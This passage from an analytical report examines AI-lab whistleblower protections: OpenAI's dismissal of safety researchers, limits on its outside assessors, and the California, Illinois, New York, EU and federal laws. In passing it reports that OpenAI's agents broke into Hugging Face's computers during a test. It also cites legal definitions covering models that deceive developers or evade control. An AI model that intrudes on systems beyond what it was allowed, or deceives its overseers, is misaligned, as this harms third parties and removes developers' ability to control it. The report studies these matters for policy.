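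Finally, they asked for an open culture and clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI replied that it encourages debate and that many of its researchers already work productively with such groups, but its statement gave no rules. In a staff memo, a research leader said the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it was true.

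OpenAI had begun to set terms for assessors before the dismissals. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), on 22 September the company published priorities and principles for their work, including time for it to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors.

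The access is real but uneven. ITPro reports that, depending on the evaluation, assessors can examine source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo will spend four months inside the company, but OpenAI can withhold information from it to protect security or intellectual property. These limits appear in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

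The rules on talking to staff are the most relevant to the dismissals. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of another safety group, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

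In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Under an agreement announced in October, Anthropic gives METR office space and internal tools and tells employees to share information with it, apart from certain categories.

The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. OpenAI kept METR but did impose restrictions. The dismissals may not have caused them, because Glaese had already wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property months earlier. OpenAI might have set much the same limits if the three had stayed.

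### The dismissals of April 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on that team before moving to reasoning research. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

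Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal. He claims that OpenAI dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, and Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that he appears not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. Management may therefore have had at least two reasons to dislike him besides the document.

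OpenAI was trying to stop leaks in general at the time. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* describes a January 2024 job advertisement for an investigator of "insider risk", posted after months of leaks. This makes a genuine leak inquiry more plausible, but it doesn't show that the inquiry identified the right people.

In both episodes, OpenAI accused people of mishandling information, and at least some of them said the real reason was their safety work. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly which action he was fired for. In 2026, Wang reported a similarly specific charge, about the executive's email, and could answer it. But Korbak and Balesni say they heard mostly broad complaints about their contact with outsiders, which are harder to rebut.

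All five had worked on safety, which could mean that OpenAI treats safety staff more harshly. But safety researchers also talk to outside evaluators more than most engineers do, which gives them more chances to break a rule, and their dismissals are more likely to make the news. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a list of everyone who committed a similar breach, including those who kept their jobs.

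### Why confidentiality matters more at higher stakes

An employee can complain about a late system card without revealing anything secret, but objecting to an opaque model design may require explaining how the design works, which is what a rival would most like to know. The strictest confidentiality rules therefore often cover the evidence for the most serious objections.

This was a particular problem for Balesni's proposal because it needed several companies to agree. An agreement has to specify which designs it covers, and that is hard to negotiate without discussing what each company is building.

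OpenAI also had good reasons to protect the information. A leak can help competitors, including the least careful ones, copy a design. Pachocki feared the kind of race that publicity about Astra might start, and the researchers thought the article had damaged their own efforts. Even Anthropic's more open agreement with METR excludes model architectures, because the company thinks they are likely to leak.

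If OpenAI's account is right, three people who understood the danger well broke important rules, either while trying to address it or for some unrelated reason, and the company lost their expertise when Astra's reasoning was becoming harder to monitor. If the researchers are right, OpenAI used confidentiality as a pretext for retaliation. Either way, a colleague with the same worry now has more reason to avoid talking to outsiders unless the company says clearly what is allowed.

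Clear rules would help even if they were strict. Employees would know whether a conversation was safe before having it, and employers would find it harder to treat accepted behaviour as misconduct afterwards. Approved contacts at an outside body could also receive secret evidence without it reaching rivals. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo provides some of this for selected staff, but other employees can't approach the assessors in confidence.

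### Whether colleagues have become quieter

There is little direct evidence so far that the dismissals have silenced anyone. The best evidence is Korbak's statement to the *Journal* that former colleagues still at OpenAI had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. But this is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute, and Korbak doesn't say how many colleagues told him this.

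Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's staff had not commented publicly on the dismissals in the days afterwards. They may have been frightened, known too little to take a side, or been following legal advice. Around the same time, Joshua Achiam agreed with the core of David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI, so at least one employee was still willing to criticise the company publicly.

Other statements about a chilling effect are predictions rather than observations. Wang warned colleagues that they "could be next, without being told why", and later worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors the truth. Pamela Mishkin, who had left OpenAI before the dismissals, expected them to discourage any dissent. These predictions are plausible, since fear of punishment discourages reporting in other workplaces.

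OpenAI could measure part of the effect by comparing the number of safety concerns that staff raised before and after October. A drop would be hard to interpret on its own, because the company also changed its safeguards over the summer and may have had fewer problems to report. The assessors, Apollo and Transluce, could ask employees directly whether they have withheld any concerns, but OpenAI currently decides which employees the assessors can ask.

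## Catastrophe thresholds in whistleblower laws

Employees who fear dismissal may still speak up if the law penalizes employers for dismissing them. Signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter complained that whistleblower laws mostly protected reports of illegal acts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) partly filled that gap by protecting some employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a rule. But the danger must be catastrophic, which the law defines by the number of casualties or the monetary value of the damage.

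### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Others may have met them without disclosing how much computing power they used.

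A frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" for making certain reports. The law defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk, so a court may have to decide.

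A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- What the developer is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, and the danger comes from a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has broken SB 53's own rules, which mostly require it to publish safety information, report incidents and follow its framework.

The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list, and members of Congress may not count as a federal authority.

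A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
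- evade the control of its developer or user

Fifty casualties is far below the thousands needed to meet the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the definition is otherwise narrow. It excludes cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, whatever their scale. It also excludes hundreds of deaths that a model causes one at a time, because they don't come from a single incident.

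Critical safety incidents have a separate definition, and most kinds involve harm that has already happened, such as death or injury caused by a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The only kind that requires no harm is one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

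### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and must send whoever files a report monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and the company's responses at least every quarter, except anyone accused in a report. OpenAI's directors had no comparable system in 2023, when they relied on a memo that one colleague had compiled in secret.

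An employee can use SB 53's anonymous reporting channel in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their concern. Someone who honestly reports a worry on thin evidence may therefore have no legal claim if the company identifies them and retaliates. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters. Identifying them would be easier if only a small safety team could use the channel.

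The rules for lawsuits are much more favourable to employees. An employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief during the case, and in doing so must consider whether other employees might be frightened into silence. An employee who wins may also recover legal fees.

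These rules would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. If one of them had given executives a protected warning and could show that it contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for mishandling information. The researchers' conversations with an outside evaluator would not be protected reports under SB 53, even if they were useful.

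California can also fine an employer for retaliation, but only up to $10,000 per violation, so damages from a lawsuit are a more serious threat. OpenAI's annualized revenue was reported at $70 billion in September 2026, which is about $10,000 every five seconds.

### How the bill became narrower

SB 53 followed a stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then asked a panel of experts for advice, which it published in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the amendments that lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. These amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, limited several kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped the independent audits that would have been required from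 2030.

Removing contractors leaves out some of the people best placed to notice a problem, since developers often hire contractors to attack their models and test them for dangerous abilities. SB 53 does not protect staff at outside evaluation organisations either.

Lawmakers followed the panel's advice in part. The panel wanted to require developers to report incidents and to let users report them too. SB 53 provides for both, but the state doesn't have to review reports from the public. The panel also considered oversight of internal testing critical, because a capable model might learn to deceive the people checking it. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but the public can't see them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that an earlier version of the bill would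 have made these risk assessments public. Without access to the assessments, outsiders depend more on insiders to report when one is wrong.

### Four concerns under Californian law

Suppose a safety evaluator, who is a covered employee, and an engineer who builds product features both work in California for a large frontier developer. The engineer has to rely mainly on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry. It protects them when they have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the law, but not when they report a danger that breaks no law.

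| Concern | Protection for the evaluator | Protection for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Late safety report | Yes, under SB 53 | Yes, under the general law |
| Skipped test that the framework required | Yes, under SB 53 | Yes, under the general law |
| Small chance of mass casualties | Probably, if the risk counts as material | None, unless the company also broke a law |
| Agent's intrusion that injured no one | Uncertain | Only with reasonable cause to believe a law was broken |

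The engineer is therefore safer complaining about a late report than about a release that might kill thousands of people. A law meant to strengthen resistance as the stakes rise would give more protection to the complaint about the release.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments no later than the launch of a new frontier model. This turned part of a voluntary promise, to publish system cards on time, into a legal duty. But a company can still publish the required summary on launch day and a fuller card weeks later. An update needs a new summary only if it substantially modifies the model, so one like OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o might not need one.

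SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and a breach can cost up to $1 million. An employee who reports a skipped test therefore has a strong case if the framework clearly requires the test, but a much weaker one if it leaves the test to management's judgement, as OpenAI's does with many of its closer checks.

A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, so it can apparently drop a test before telling the public. An employee who didn't know about the change could still be protected, because the law requires only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a rule.

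OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework, but the company wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European law. If the legally binding framework does not include the promise, breaking the promise would not necessarily violate SB 53.

Suppose an evaluator believes that a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people with a biological weapon, and that the company has followed all its rules. The possible death toll is far above SB 53's threshold of 50, but the law does not specify how probable a harm must be for the risk to be "material". The evaluator must also show reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial.

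The casualty threshold also ranks dangers oddly. A release certain to kill 40 people falls below the threshold, even though its expected death toll is four times the ten deaths expected here.

The engineer would have no protection for making the same report unless the company had also misled the public. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. An engineer could therefore report a violation after seeing test results that contradicted the published report, but not if the published report was honest and the engineer thought the risk it described was unacceptable.

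If an agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and nobody is hurt, the intrusion is probably not a critical safety incident under SB 53 unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. If it isn't, SB 53 does not require the developer to report it, and an employee who reveals it is not exposing a breach of the reporting duty.

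The evaluator could argue that the intrusion is evidence of a larger danger, since SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks as a route to catastrophe. The argument would be strong if the agent could attack a hospital network or a power grid, but weak if it had only guessed a password. The engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the intrusion broke some other law. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack makes that belief easier to defend, but the state sued four months after the attack, too late to reassure anyone who was deciding in July whether to object.

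An employee who had warned about the test beforehand might have had even less protection. For example, SB 53 would have protected the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring only if they were covered employees who could reasonably link that monitoring to a catastrophic risk, or employees of any kind who could link it to a breach of the law. The Institute for Law & AI criticises SB 53 for not protecting people who warn, even internally, that a critical safety incident might happen.

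### Illinois, New York and the European Union

Illinois has gone further than California, but mostly outside its new AI law. The governor signed that law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its whistleblower section is nearly the same as the one in California's SB 53, with the same casualty threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the anonymous channel and monthly updates as improvements on California's law, but SB 53 also requires both.

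Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends, protects any employee who in good faith tells a government agency, a supervisor or a board member about "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". It doesn't require a minimum number of casualties or a broken rule. If Illinois law governed the engineer's job, the engineer could therefore report the small chance of mass casualties with its protection.

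Employees in Illinois will wait longer for protection when they report a skipped test, because large developers there don't have to publish and follow a framework until 2028. Independent auditors will then check compliance each year, and could find a skipped test without an employee risking their job. SB 315's whistleblower section doesn't mention contractors either. A separate Illinois bill, HB 3506, would count contractors, subcontractors and even unpaid advisers as employees if they work on critical risks.

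New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. But the state's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and reports of danger to the public. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this danger can be significant harm to a single person. An engineer in New York may therefore be better protected than one in California, even though only California has a whistleblower law written for AI.

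The European Union protects people who report breaches of its AI Act through its general whistleblower directive. The directive covers rule-breaking, so it would help an employee who reports a neglected legal duty more than one who objects to a risky but lawful decision. Unlike SB 53, it also protects the whistleblower's family members. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI, an employee might stay silent to protect a partner's job.

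### The federal whistleblower bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, with support from both parties. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that he tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and that it was still pending in early November. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers.

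The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report to a regulator, Congress or a supervisor, among others. As in Illinois's general law, the danger must be substantial and specific, with no minimum number of casualties. Anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but point out two gaps that matter for the four concerns. First, the bill protects reports of danger only if the company has "failed to appropriately respond", but it doesn't define an appropriate response, so a company could hold one meeting about the small chance of mass casualties and argue that it had responded. Second, the bill covers violations of federal law but not state law. A late safety report or a skipped test might break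 SB 53 without breaking any federal rule, so the bill would leave both to the states.

The table compares what each law requires of someone who reports a danger when no rule has been broken.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | Who can report | Size of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Covered employees | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Covered employees | Same as California |
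| Illinois's Whistleblower Act | In force | Any employee | Substantial and specific |
| New York's general law | In force | Employees and contractors | Can be significant harm to one person |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in early November | Current and former employees, contractors | Substantial and specific, with no appropriate response |

### Whether a federal law would replace the state protections

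Two other federal proposals could weaken these state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. They later split it up and introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, that bill was waiting for a committee hearing.

For three years, the draft would block state laws on how companies build AI models. In a document quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office says that whistleblower standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level". State attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. The draft has its own whistleblower protections, so employees would not necessarily be less protected. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026)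 argues that the draft blocks so many state laws that it would do more harm than good as written, even though he considers it the best federal framework proposed by that time.

Anthropic's private draft bill, which Politico reported on 16 October 2026, would require developers to maintain whistleblower protections, but its effect on state protections is harder to judge. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would override state rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives a similar list. Neither list includes state whistleblower protections, so the draft may leave those in SB 53 and SB 315 in place.

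The whistleblower protections would still lose much of their force, because they cover people who report breaches of the disclosure and incident rules that the draft federal law would override. If California could no longer require a safety report at launch, publishing one late would no longer break Californian law. An engineer who reported the delay would be protected only if the federal law imposed a similar duty and protected people who reported breaches of it. Covered employees would still be protected if they reported a catastrophic danger.

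Anthropic supported SB 53, including its whistleblower rules, though The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* notes that it already preferred federal regulation. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Its draft federal bill is consistent with that statement only if the bill counts as a strong federal law. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi thinks it does not, because it overrides more state law than the FRONTIER Act and has weaker enforcement. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite the part on state law, so the final effect on whistleblowers is unknown.

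### Should protection depend on a number of deaths?

A high threshold keeps a small government office from receiving every disagreement about a model's risks. The Institute for Law & AI says California's agencies still need access to experts who can assess such reports. If the agencies received hundreds of complaints about ordinary product flaws, they might overlook one about a biological weapon. Restricting reports of danger to covered employees has a similar benefit, since those employees usually know the most about the risk.

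A high threshold also limits how often employees reveal trade secrets in their reports, but SB 53 protects those secrets in other ways. It limits who can receive a report, so lowering the casualty threshold would not give employees a right to publish anything. It also exempts reports to the attorney general from public records requests, and officials must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before they pass a report to another part of government.

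Employees have to decide whether a danger meets the threshold before they know whether they are protected. Suppose an evaluator would lose $2 million if dismissed and thinks that reporting carries a 30% chance of dismissal. For simplicity, assume the evaluator would recover everything if the law applied and nothing if it didn't. If the evaluator is 90% sure that the law applies, the expected loss from reporting is $60,000. If the threshold is unclear and the evaluator is only 50% sure, the expected loss is $300,000, five times as much, even though the danger and the company's conduct are the same.

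The reasonable-cause standard reduces this problem, because employees don't have to prove that more than 50 people would have died. But evidence for reasonable cause also tends to emerge late. A gap in monitoring or a strange result in one test rarely indicates how many people could die. By the time someone can estimate that number well, the company may already have trained the model and promised it to customers.

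The right threshold also depends on its purpose. Anthropic's draft uses almost the same figures as SB 53 to decide when the government may ask a court to block a model. A high threshold is easier to justify there because blocking a model can cost a company billions of dollars. Protecting an employee who speaks to the attorney general costs far less, and officials can dismiss a weak report after reading it. Lawmakers could therefore keep the 50-casualty test for emergency powers and use Illinois's broader test for whistleblowers.

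Better protection might still not lead to many more reports. In other workplaces, people speak up more readily when they think someone can act on what they say. If a Californian developer is endangering the public but has broken no law, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene. The evaluator in the third example could be fully protected and still decide that a report would achieve nothing.

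From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must report each year, in anonymized and aggregated form, on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. These will be the first official figures on how employees use SB 53. They will not include warnings given only to managers or through a company's anonymous channel, so the public will still not know how often staff object internally.
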